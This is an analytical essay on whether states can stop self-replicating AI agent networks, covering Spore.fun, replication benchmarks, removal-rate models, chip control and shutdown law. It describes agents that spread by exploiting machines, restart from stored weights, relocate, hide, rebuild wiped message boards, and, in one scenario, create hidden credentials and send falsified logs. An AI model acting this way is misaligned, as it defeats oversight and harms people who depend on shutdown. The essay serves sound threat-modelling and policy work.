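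Spore.fun, the platform where agents breed other agents, is the best-documented attempt to make an agent network pay for itself. Hu and Rong followed it for four months and interviewed two of its developers for *Spore in the Wild* (2025). The first agent launched in December 2024. An agent could reproduce once its token value reached $500,000, and it had to destroy itself if it failed to get there within a set time, such as 14 days.

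The first agent had two offspring, and the next three generations numbered six, four and one. The reproduction number was therefore 2, 3, about 0.7 and 0.25 in turn. By 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still alive. All thirteen descendants had died out in under five months, without any government acting against them. The original agent's token had a market value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072, enough to rent the eight-chip server above for almost ten months.

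People also helped keep the agents running, despite the project's slogan, "AI must be created only by AI". Automated traders wiped out one generation of agents by buying up new tokens the moment they went on sale. The developers wrote a separate patch to protect each of the next two generations. Hu and Rong call these interventions crucial to the agents' survival. The agents also depended on X to attract buyers, and X capped their posts and could suspend them. Internet trolls changed how one agent spoke by repeating an insult until it entered the agent's memory.

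Hu and Rong reported in their 2025 case study that the developers had a "kill switch" that could end any agent at will, but in 2026 they wrote that the people who launched the first agents could not shut them down. The developers may have given up the switch later, but the 2025 results come from agents that somebody could have stopped. In a smaller experiment, the AI company Nous Research had earlier sealed an agent in a trusted execution environment as an art project called *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*.

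If a network of design B runs out of money, the cloud firms close its accounts and it shrinks within days or weeks. A network on hijacked machines can carry on, because the victims pay. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, adds that an agent living on a blockchain freezes when its wallet is empty, and that anyone can revive it years later by sending it funds. This is true of the wallet and any program stored on the blockchain, but the large model that drives the agent runs on a rented machine elsewhere. A revived agent would also need to find a host that still served the model.

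A network's survival also depends on how its copies share money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes one arrangement in which every copy pays into and draws from a wallet that the developer set up. This suits a developer who wants the profits, but it also lets the developer cut off the whole network's funds by emptying one wallet. Separate wallets would remove that weakness, along with the developer's reason to build the network. *Self-Sovereign Agent* therefore predicts that shared wallets will appear first.

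### Credentials

A network of design B needs accounts at cloud firms, which usually ask for a payment card and may also ask for proof of identity. In design C, a wallet key may be enough to rent a machine on a permissionless marketplace, and a stolen password may give access to a hijacked one. Agents can also need credentials for services other than compute. For example, the Spore.fun agents needed X's developer tools to post automatically, and X required a verified phone number from accounts that used those tools.

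When a cloud firm revokes an account, every copy of the agent running under it stops. A network spread over many accounts loses only the copies under that account, but it must pass another identity check to replace them. Losing a wallet key is worse for the agent, because nobody can reissue the key and the money can never be recovered.

Agents can already get a kind of identity without going through a company. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on public blockchains and publishing reviews of their work. The standard attracted more than 170,000 registrations in its first few months, but the study flagged 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum and 90.6 percent on Base, another blockchain, as probable fakes run by the same few parties. An identity that anyone can create in bulk does little to persuade a stranger to hire an agent or rent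 it a server.

### Coordination

Copies can coordinate with very little, as the wiki and the package server in this year's OpenAI incidents showed. A network may also have a central controller that assigns the work. Copies that cannot decide for themselves what to do next are useless without it. Copies that are full agents become less effective when they lose contact, but they keep running.

In Anthropic's tests with small models, contact between copies helped agents reproduce. According to Nolan, when agents left notes for later copies of themselves, their success rate at setting up the model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. Wiping the notes would have slowed reproduction without affecting any running copy. But agents may build a replacement, as OpenAI learned when it wiped its agents' board.

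### Tests of self-replication

*RepliBench*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, set the baseline for measuring whether an agent can gather these supplies itself. It covers obtaining weights, installing them on new machines, obtaining money or compute, and keeping hold of the machines. Its 20 families of tasks include opening an account with Amazon's cloud service, fabricating a photograph and identity document good enough to fool a simple check, and setting up copies on several machines so that those copies can make more.

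The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine. The scoring was generous. One success in ten attempts was enough, so a model that succeeds 7 percent of the time would have about a 52 percent chance of passing if the attempts were independent. All the models failed the identity check. They also struggled to keep copies running and to get past realistic protections around model weights. Scores then rose quickly, from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had no evidence of them trying to replicate spontaneously.

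RepliBench tested the steps separately, and in 2026 Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested them together. They gave one agent a single prompt on a machine in Canada. With no human intervention, it copied itself to a machine in the United States, and its successors went on to Finland and India. The testers stopped the sequence after 2 hours and 41 minutes, with the last copy in working order.

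Most individual attempts failed. Qwen3.5-122B, a larger relative of the model in that run, gained full control of the target in 64 percent of the runs it did not refuse, but it produced a working copy in only 19 percent. More runs failed when the agent handed the copying to a second agent than at any other step, often because the second agent could not find the model files. Each target had one easily exploited flaw and no defences. Claude and GPT models had to copy Qwen's weights because their own stay with their developers, so Opus 4.6's score of 81 percent does not mean it could have escaped from Anthropic.

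A high failure rate matters less if copies of an agent can keep trying. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), an agent using a model small enough to run on a single chip spread through an isolated, deliberately vulnerable test network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, over fifteen seven-day experiments, the agent copied itself to an average of 20.4 of 33 machines and reached up to seven generations. Individual attacks often failed, but other copies returned to the same targets until one succeeded.

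In October, Anthropic tested whether all this could happen without a data centre. GLM-5.2 completed the full copying cycle in a network of eight simulated Android devices, reaching all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model tested did so, although smaller ones managed many of the steps. If small models improve at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect one to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They estimate that a population of such copies would double every few days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about a thousand in a month.

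Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the software project Rocky Linux, replied that Anthropic had "engineered" the experiment to succeed. The researchers' software had launched the agents and told them to spread, and the target devices required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server, because the simulated devices were too small for it. Anyone who found that server could have stopped the spread, so the trial did not demonstrate design C. Kurtzer's criticism applies less to Air and colleagues' experiment, where the agents had to break in and each copy ran on its own weights, but those agents needed expensive chips. No test has yet combined cheap devices with a model that fits on them and can direct its own copying.

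All these agents were following instructions to spread. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested whether agents would replicate without being told to, by having them run a computing service under pressure. Some models made copies in every trial. When the models were told not to use more of the system's resources, the replication rate of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 90 to 20 percent, and the Claude models stopped replicating entirely. Copying a service to keep up with demand is ordinary engineering, so the result is better evidence of careless use of resources than of a drive to survive.

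Models newer than those in these tests are already in use. Anthropic says in its system card that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the strongest hacking abilities of any models it had released. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after the incidents in its hacking tests. Yet neither Anthropic nor OpenAI still uses self-replication as a test that can delay a release. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic dropped it from the relevant thresholds of its safety policy in 2026, and OpenAI moved it to a list of research topics.

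## How much of a network one state must reach to stop it

A state can remove copies only from machines it can seize or whose owners it can command. Whether this shrinks the whole network depends on how many copies land on those machines, how fast the state removes them, and how fast the others multiply abroad. The small model below illustrates this with numbers for designs B and C. It is not a forecast, because nobody has measured these rates in a real agent network.

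### A model of one state and the rest of the world

Suppose that each copy makes *b* new copies a day, and that a share *s* of new copies lands in the acting state. The state removes copies there at a daily rate *d*₁, so a copy lasts 1/*d*₁ days on average. Abroad, other governments, cloud firms and machine owners remove copies at a lower rate, *d*₀. A copy therefore makes *b*/*d*₁ successors if it lands in the acting state and *b*/*d*₀ if it lands abroad. The reproduction number is the average of the two, weighted by where new copies land:

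*R* = *s*·*b*/*d*₁ + (1 − *s*)·*b*/*d*₀

Suppose *b* is 0.10, so each copy makes one new copy every ten days. Suppose also that *d*₁ is 0.5 and *d*₀ is 0.04, so a copy lasts two days in the acting state and 25 days abroad. A copy then leaves 0.2 successors in the acting state or 2.5 abroad. If half of new copies land in the acting state, *R* is 1.35 and the network grows, even though this state removes copies more than twelve times as fast as other states do. If 70 percent land there, *R* is 0.89 and the network shrinks. The network stops growing when the share reaches about 65 percent.

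| Share landing in the acting state | *R* | Number of copies in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.27 | doubles every 13 days |
| 50% | 1.35 | doubles every 45 days |
| 70% | 0.89 | halves every 137 days |
| 90% | 0.43 | halves every 25 days |

The times in the last column come from the daily growth rate *r* that solves 1 = *s*·*b*/(*r* + *d*₁) + (1 − *s*)·*b*/(*r* + *d*₀). Global suppression can be very slow. At a share of 70 percent, a network of 1,000 copies would take almost four years to shrink to one.

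Faster removal at home does little to lower the required share. Even if the state removed every copy the moment it arrived, *R* would fall below 1 only if *s* exceeded 1 − *d*₀/*b*, which is 60 percent, compared with 65 percent when removal takes two days. If removal at home still takes two days, doubling the removal rate abroad, so that copies there last 12.5 days, lowers the required share to 24 percent. If nobody abroad removes copies, those copies go on making successors indefinitely, and the state can stop the network only if it can reach every copy.

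The state could easily mistake suppressing copies at home for stopping the network. At a share of 50 percent, only about a tenth of the running copies are in the acting state at any time, because copies last much longer elsewhere. The state's police would see few copies while the worldwide total doubled every six or seven weeks.

Researchers at IBM found a similar split between local and worldwide control in early computer viruses. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) describes the same threshold, with a virus able to spread widely only if its "birth rate" exceeds its "death rate". In six years of monitoring several hundred thousand PCs, the researchers had seen fewer than a tenth of the thousands of known viruses in real incidents. An earlier paper, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), attributed this partly to many viruses being below the threshold.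 Antivirus software could protect an organisation very well, but the researchers concluded that it had not caused the big worldwide changes in virus prevalence. The Brain virus, for example, spread through floppy disks used to start computers and declined once most PCs started from hard disks. That change lowered the virus's birth rate everywhere, which no single organisation could have done.

### How large a share one state might have

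Nobody can yet measure *s* for an agent network, but other distributed systems give a rough idea. *The Cloud Strikes Back* (Balduf, Keizer and colleagues, 2023) mapped IPFS, a file-storage network with no central operator, and found 47.4 percent of its servers in the United States, 13.7 percent in Germany and 5.2 percent in South Korea. If new copies of an agent landed in the same proportions, the model would give *R* = 1.41 if the United States acted alone, 1.09 if Germany joined and acted equally fast, and 0.98 if South Korea did too.

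IPFS is most like design B, since data centres hosted almost 80 percent of these servers. Three cloud providers hosted 51.9 percent of them. A government that could command such companies wherever their machines were would have a larger *s* than the share of servers on its territory.

For design C, the closest guide is SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, produced with the internet-scanning company Censys. Over 293 days, it found 175,108 publicly reachable machines running open-weight models in 130 countries. Fifty-six percent were on the networks of telecoms companies, including those that serve households. The researchers could not classify the networks of 16 to 19 percent, depending on the method. A scan could find these machines because their owners had exposed them through a software setting. Agents trying to hide would be harder to count, and harder still to remove.

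### Moving, restarting and hiding

Agents that can choose where to rent machines will avoid a country where copies last two days. If only a tenth of new copies run there, *R* is 2.27, only slightly below the 2.5 it would be if the state did no more than everyone else. Botnets are a partial precedent. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) cites evidence that a takedown in one region spread both benefits and crime to other regions.

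A network can also drift abroad without any agent choosing to move. The formula for *R* assumes that a new copy's location does not depend on its parent's. *The Interaction between Seasonality and Pulsed Interventions against Malaria* warns that such an average is generally wrong if the hosts that cause the most infections are also more likely to be infected. The standard remedy, explained in *Mathematical epidemiology*, is the next-generation matrix, a table of how many successors a copy in each place produces in each place. Its largest eigenvalue is *R*. Suppose nine-tenths of new copies stay on their parent's side of the border. A copy abroad then produces 2.25 successors abroad and 0.25 in the acting state, while a copy in the acting state produces 0.18 there and 0.02 abroad. *R* is 2.25, even if half of the network started in the acting state.

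Stored weights can keep a network running even when *R* is below 1. At a share of 70 percent, each restarted copy leads to a line of about nine copies, including itself, and each copy lasts 8.9 days on average. If somebody restarts one copy a day, about 81 copies will be running at any time. Ten restarts a day will sustain about 810. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, proves that if the source of new copies keeps expanding, the expected number of copies can grow without limit even though each copy produces fewer than one successor on average.

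The state also could not safely relax once the last running copy was gone, because copies could be restarted. If copies then lasted 25 days everywhere, a single restarted copy and its descendants would have a 40 percent chance of dying out by luck. With five separate restarts, there would be only a 1 percent chance that all of them died out.

Agents may also learn to last longer. At a share of 70 percent, the network starts growing again if copies survive 3.6 days in the acting state instead of two, or 29 days abroad instead of 25. Selection could have the same effect without any agent learning. Suppose ten copies in 1,000 have inherited a way of hiding that lets them last ten days in the acting state. Those ten have an *R* of 1.45, while the other copies have an *R* of 0.89. The total would fall for about three months and then rise as the descendants of those ten became a larger share of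 the network.

Cadotte adds that switching between two effective policies can be worse than keeping either. For example, under one policy, each copy on a cloud server might leave two successors on home computers, while copies on home computers leave none. Under the other, each copy on a home computer would leave two successors on cloud servers, while copies on cloud servers leave none. Either policy alone would end the network within two generations, but alternating them could double the network every generation.

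### Limits on the network's size

A shortage of suitable machines helps the state. Suppose there are *K* such machines and an attempt to copy fails if the target already has a copy. The network then levels off at *K* × (1 − 1/*R*) copies, which is 60 percent of the machines at *R* = 2.5 and 26 percent at *R* = 1.35. Enforcement that lowered *R* from 2.5 to 1.35 could therefore cut the network's final size by more than half, even without suppressing it globally. The limit is lower for larger models. In a forum discussion, *AI 2027 rogue replication timeline*, one contributor reasoned that agents roughly as good as people at many tasks would be too large to exceed a few million copies.

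Small networks may have a further weakness if their agents depend on one another's help. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model agents that pool their discoveries to break into machines, so that their chance of success rises with their number. Below a critical size the population declines, and above it the population grows:

*N*crit = *N*ref × [(1 − *p*ref)/(1 − *p*crit)]^(1/*β*)

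Here *p*ref is the chance of success for a test group of *N*ref agents, *p*crit is the chance at which additions balance losses, and *β* measures how much collaboration helps. In one of the paper's examples, a test group of 16 agents succeeds 10 percent of the time, *p*crit is 20 percent and *β* is 0.035, so the critical size is about 463 agents.

In the simpler model, a network with *R* above 1 recovers from any raid that misses a few copies. But in Crawley and Tanaka's example, a network of 2,000 agents would die out if a single raid removed more than 77 percent of them at once, and would regrow if the raid removed 70 percent. A lasting increase in the rate of losses would have an even larger effect. If the authorities raised that rate by half, break-even would be 30 percent and the critical size about 21,000 agents.

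These figures are very sensitive to *β*, which Crawley and Tanaka chose for illustration. They call their theory a toy model and do not claim that any existing population is near such a threshold. OpenAI's published data on teams of agents doing hacking-related tasks cover teams of at most 16.

### Cutting the links between agents

Removing copies also removes links through which the remaining copies communicate. Cohen, Erez and colleagues calculated how many members of a network must disappear at random before it breaks into small, disconnected pieces (*Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, 2000).

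A message that reaches an agent over one link can travel further only if that agent has another link. On average, the agents that messages reach have *κ* − 1 onward links, where *κ* is the mean of the squared number of links divided by the mean number. The squares appear because messages are likelier to reach well-connected agents. If the authorities remove a fraction *p* of agents at random, only 1 − *p* of the onward links still lead anywhere. The network holds together as long as (*κ* − 1)(1 − *p*) is above 1, so it falls apart at

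*p*c = 1 − 1/(*κ* − 1)

In a random network whose agents average 10 links, the mean square of the number of links is 110. Dividing this by the mean gives a *κ* of 11, so the authorities would have to remove 90 percent of the agents to break the network into small, disconnected groups. If links had nothing to do with location, a state that removed the half of the agents within its borders would leave about 99 percent of the rest connected to one another.

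Hubs, the agents or servers with far more links than most, make a network harder to break by removing agents at random but easier to break by targeting the hubs themselves. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 agents have 802 links each and the rest have two, so that the average is again 10. Random removal would have to take out 99.8 percent of the agents to break the network apart. Removing just the 1,000 hubs would also break it apart, because the other agents would lose four-fifths of their links. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) found that a map of the internet's constituent networks broke apart when the best-connected 3 percent were removed. Communication suffers even earlier, according to *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2001), because messages must take much longer routes as the network nears its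 breaking point.

Engineers can build networks that stay connected after losing most of their servers. When Balduf and colleagues simulated removing 90 percent of IPFS servers at random, 96 percent of the rest stayed connected. When they removed the best-connected servers first, the network split completely only after about 60 percent were gone. A single state could do that only if most of the best-connected servers were within its reach, so moving them abroad would prevent it.

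Hubs can also affect how fast copies spread. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated defences against Code-Red, a worm that had infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours. With filters at three-quarters of customer networks, the worm could still reach more than 25 percent of vulnerable machines in a day. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers held it below 5 percent. Against a worm that probed ten times as fast, filters at even the top 100 providers, which covered 99.7 percent of the paths, could not keep infections below 18 percent. An agent that carries a large model copies itself far more slowly than a worm, which gives defenders more time.

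All these link thresholds assume that the survivors do not make new links, but OpenAI's agents had a new message board within about a day of the tests resuming. A copy restarted from storage also needs a way to rejoin the network. New IPFS servers join through a few "bootstrap" servers whose addresses are written into the software. If an agent network relied on a similar list, the authorities could prevent restarted copies from rejoining by taking down the listed servers.

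A copy cut off from the others still runs if it has its own weights, so breaking the links between copies does not by itself achieve even domestic suppression. But it could lower *b*, since notes from earlier copies nearly doubled agents' success rate in Anthropic's tests with small models. If losing contact cut *b* by the same factor, *R* at a share of 50 percent would fall from 1.35 to 0.72, and the network would shrink even if the state removed copies no faster.

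Cutting links can also change what agents do. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models rogue behaviour that passes from agent to agent in messages. The behaviour's reproduction number is how many handoffs an agent makes while rogue, multiplied by the chance that each recipient turns rogue. With six handoffs and a chance of one in four, the number is 1.5 and the behaviour spreads. Blocking half of the messages would reduce it to 0.75, and the behaviour would die out while every agent kept running.

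## Control through chips, data centres and electricity

Of the resources a network of AI agents needs, computing hardware is the easiest for a state to find. Model weights fit on any large drive and a wallet key fits on a scrap of paper, but a large model runs well only on expensive chips that few companies make. Many of these chips are in buildings that use a lot of electricity and whose addresses and owners are known. A state can switch off machines that are running copies of the model, or it can limit who gets suitable chips, which reduces the number of machines a network could ever occupy.

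### Where the chips are

The most detailed public count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), is from March 2025, so its figures are now rough. It catalogued 500 large computing clusters, which held an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. About 75 percent of the catalogued computing power was in the United States and 15 percent in China. Companies owned about 80 percent, up from 40 percent in 2019. The largest cluster, Elon Musk's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips.

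American companies also dominate cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took roughly 29, 20 and 13 percent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. These figures cover all cloud services, not only AI. All three companies have data centres in many countries, so a US government order to Amazon's head office in Seattle might shut down a server in Frankfurt, unless German law prevented it.

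If new copies were distributed across countries in proportion to the 2025 figures and the United States acted alone, the model in the last section would give a reproduction number of 0.78, and the network would halve in size about every 66 days. If China acted alone, the reproduction number would be about 2.2. On these numbers, only the United States could hope to suppress the network worldwide by itself.

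But the catalogue lists places that could train a large model, and an agent network only has to run one. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, that running a model takes much less compute than training one, so many more sites could do it, and these sites are smaller and harder to notice.

Training a model takes far more computation than running an agent on it. By the usual approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text, while running the model takes two per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Training a model on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes as much computation as running it on 45 trillion. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would take about 14,000 years to process that many, and a thousand agents would take about 14 years.

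A server with eight large chips, enough to run the open-weight model GLM-5.2 at 4-bit precision, takes up about a fifth of a standard rack and draws about 10 kilowatts, as much as four or five electric ovens. Universities, hospitals and medium-sized firms own such servers. A network that avoided the big American clouds could have far less than 75 percent of its copies within American reach.

### Stopping a model that its developer still serves

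None of this matters much in design A, as one case shows. On 12 June 2026, a US Commerce Department directive under national-security export controls barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), this included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.

That evening, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic switched both models off for all users worldwide. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear that the directive had not asked for this. But Anthropic served all its customers from one shared cloud service, and The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* reports that the company shut the models down for everyone rather than try to sort users by nationality. By several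 accounts, the directive was the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release. The letter that followed required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models and threatened penalties. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding.

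Every agent running on Fable 5 lost access to the model that evening, whatever country it was acting in. The government could do this because Anthropic controlled the machines that held the weights, and because Anthropic was an American company preparing to sell shares to the public and had a lot to lose. A government without that leverage over the company could not have done the same.

The control amounted to suppressing two models worldwide. Anthropic kept the weights and has since released Fable 5.1. Its older Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout, so the operator of an agent network could have switched the agents to Opus or another company's model, though these were somewhat weaker. To stop such a network, a state would have to reach every company whose model the agents could use, or get those companies to recognise and refuse the agents. Nobody was resisting the control either,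 and the government feared what people might do with Fable 5 but did not allege that the model had escaped.

A repeat would probably also take the form of a letter to one company. The Biden administration created a standing export category for model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. The Commerce Department formally abolished the category in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

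### The six rungs

Colgan and his co-authors ask what American authorities could do if nobody at the developer can or will switch the model off. They rank the possible responses, starting with the most precise and least disruptive and ending with a power cut as the last resort.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
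| 2. Disconnect the agent voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has accounts or keys that no person knows of |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or has been compromised, and a court order takes time |
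| 5. Compel others to cut its network links | Internet carriers and exchanges, owners of shared data centres | Many private parties must act, one missed link is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnect it from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses compute abroad |

In design A, the third rung is usually enough. In design B, an authority would have to repeat the fourth rung at every cloud firm that hosts copies. In design C, there may be no facility to shut down, and the sixth rung would mean cutting off everyone in the homes and offices where copies run.

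Colgan and colleagues see four ways for the earlier rungs to fail. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act because the system is operating autonomously. The system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people in charge may not agree in time that they have lost control. A capable agent could cause all four together, for instance by deceiving staff or feeding them false data, so Colgan and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat the combination as an unlikely coincidence.

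They may be right about future systems, but the recorded failures are more ordinary. OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' message board in late May 2026 and let the tests continue, without any agent tricking them into it. OpenAI has since been trying to automate the first steps. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with one AI system monitoring the reasoning of others. That would speed up the first three rungs inside OpenAI but would not affect copies elsewhere.

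#### A worked scenario

The white paper suggests that officials would probably ignore legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. Its main example is therefore a less dramatic but harder case, a moderately dangerous agent on hardware that somebody could identify.

A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's closed weights for private use, adapts the model for commercial hacking work, and runs the resulting agent on leased data centre capacity. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its machines, so the third rung fails. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, and the second rung fails because nobody has a complete list of them. The agent starts extracting payments disguised as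 consulting fees. It also sends the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

This agent is hardly a distributed network. It has one deployer, a known landlord, and a model from a company that knows whom it licensed. If the authorities would struggle here, they would struggle more with design B, which repeats the same problem at dozens of sites in several countries. The scenario also shows that closed weights do not guarantee design A, since a developer gives up its ability to switch the model off when it lets a customer run the model on the customer's own hardware.

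#### Backup power

The white paper lists five ways an order to cut the power could fail. They include trouble finding where the agent physically runs, backup power on the site, and legal and institutional uncertainty about who may do what. The paper cites two recent events in which data centres lost grid power and kept running.

Data centres in Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of them, have gone without grid power several times. In July 2024 a transmission line failed and about 1,500 megawatts of data centres dropped off the grid. In February 2025 around 40 data centres switched to backup generators after another line fault. A substation fire in Loudoun County that summer left data centres on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*. Operators install generators so that the servers keep running if the grid connection fails.

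A state could seize the generators or block fuel deliveries. But officials who can enter the building to stop the generators can also switch off servers, and could choose only those running the agents. Cutting the power makes most sense when officials know the building but cannot enter it or cannot tell which servers the agents are using. Even then, it would mostly affect other customers. By the earlier estimate, a thousand agents might need six servers drawing about 60 kilowatts, while a 100-megawatt data centre uses more than 1,600 times as much, nearly all of it for other customers.

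Disconnecting many large sites at once could also damage the grid. A sudden fall in demand forces the operator to take power stations offline just as quickly, as The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) explains. The Texas grid operator has estimated that losing more than about 2,600 megawatts of demand at once would put its system at risk of failure. A government would have to stagger the disconnections, which would give the agents time to respond.

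Some data centres may soon need little power from the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that 59 data centres planned to build their own power supplies, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts. Only a minority intend to run mostly on their own power, and local opposition and doubts about reliability have held back some projects.

#### Agents that move first

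The white paper excludes agents that can quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. It concedes that shutting down an agent is unlikely to work if the agent can move faster than the authorities can detect it and issue an order. It also says that some agents seem able to transfer to almost any device. This claim is too strong for an agent that carries its own large model, since the household devices in Anthropic's tests ran even a modest model very slowly.

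Authorities would still have little time to act, because a large model can move between data centres in a few hours, and an agent that rents its next server does not have to break into it. If a shutdown order took a week, the agent would by then have left the data centre or be running in several others as well.

### Who may order a shutdown

In the United States, the law is the main source of delay in cutting power to a data centre. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) summarises the Brown finding as "essentially no way" to power down a data centre rapidly. The people who wrote the grid's rules did not imagine having to disconnect an industrial site urgently because its computers were causing harm thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order a disconnection, and Colgan and colleagues regard the courts as the realistic route if private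 firms will not act.

The federal government does use emergency powers over electricity, but for a different purpose. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to switch to their backup generators, which freed power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The servers stayed on, whereas stopping an agent would require shutting them down.

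Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power suits design A. If the model's weights are open, the provider can withdraw only its own copy, and if nobody admits to running a network of copies, the Commission has no provider to fine.

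Britain has no comparable statute. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage, for example by disrupting energy supplies or communications. The regulations can prohibit activities and allow officials to confiscate property, which seems to cover switching off servers. Parliament must approve them within seven days, and they lapse after 30. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would also let ministers give directions to large data centres on national-security grounds. These powers could achieve domestic suppression in design B, but they would not reach a model served from abroad, for example from Virginia.

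Under rules in force since 2023, Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service and can have technical measures taken against foreign services that break the rules. The state also owns China's main grid companies, so an order to cut off a data centre's electricity would involve fewer independent parties than in the United States, although the data centre's backup generators would still start.

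#### Bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use it after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

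Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would cover an AI system if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if a company ignored an emergency order. In late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu wanted it passed before the end of the year.

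The bill would probably not have applied to the incident that preceded it. It covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The OpenAI agents were using an unreleased model in a test. The 15-day deadline is also long compared with the attack, which lasted three days.

The bill offers little control over designs B and C. A developer cannot keep an off switch for weights that strangers have downloaded, and a network that runs such weights on rented servers has no $500 million operator. Colgan and colleagues object more generally that current proposals specify who should decide to stop a system but not how to carry out the decision.

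The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* opposes the bill outright. One real danger is that a built-in shutdown mechanism would attract attackers, who could use it to turn off systems that hospitals or banks rely on. Allowing more people and machines to trigger the switch would make shutdown faster but increase this danger.

A second bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers transparency, outside audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would bar states from adding obligations in these areas, although one sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI wants mandatory reporting and "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident. Incident reports might at least shorten the delay between the first warning signs and a shutdown, which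 lasted weeks in 2026.

### Checking who rents the compute

A state can also act before an agent gets a machine. Know-your-customer rules, which banks have followed for decades, can require cloud firms to identify customers before renting them servers. Firms typically check identity documents, a payment method and lists of banned parties.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud firms to verify the identities of foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models with potentially dangerous hacking abilities. The reporting requirement would miss a network of agents that runs models without training them. The identity check would catch some agents, but not those that rent computing power in an American's name or from a foreign firm.

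A January 2026 rule that allowed some advanced chips into China imposed a narrower duty. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that buyers may include cloud firms and data centres that rent the chips out, and that the screening should exclude parties that are on American prohibited lists or have ties to foreign militaries. A person who is not listed and has no such ties would pass the screening, even if they were renting a server for a rogue agent.

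An agent today might fake an identity document better than the models AISI tested in 2025, pay somebody to open an account, or use an account that has already passed an identity check. The agent in the Brown scenario never faces a check, because its deployer is a verified customer. Permissionless compute doesn't require one.

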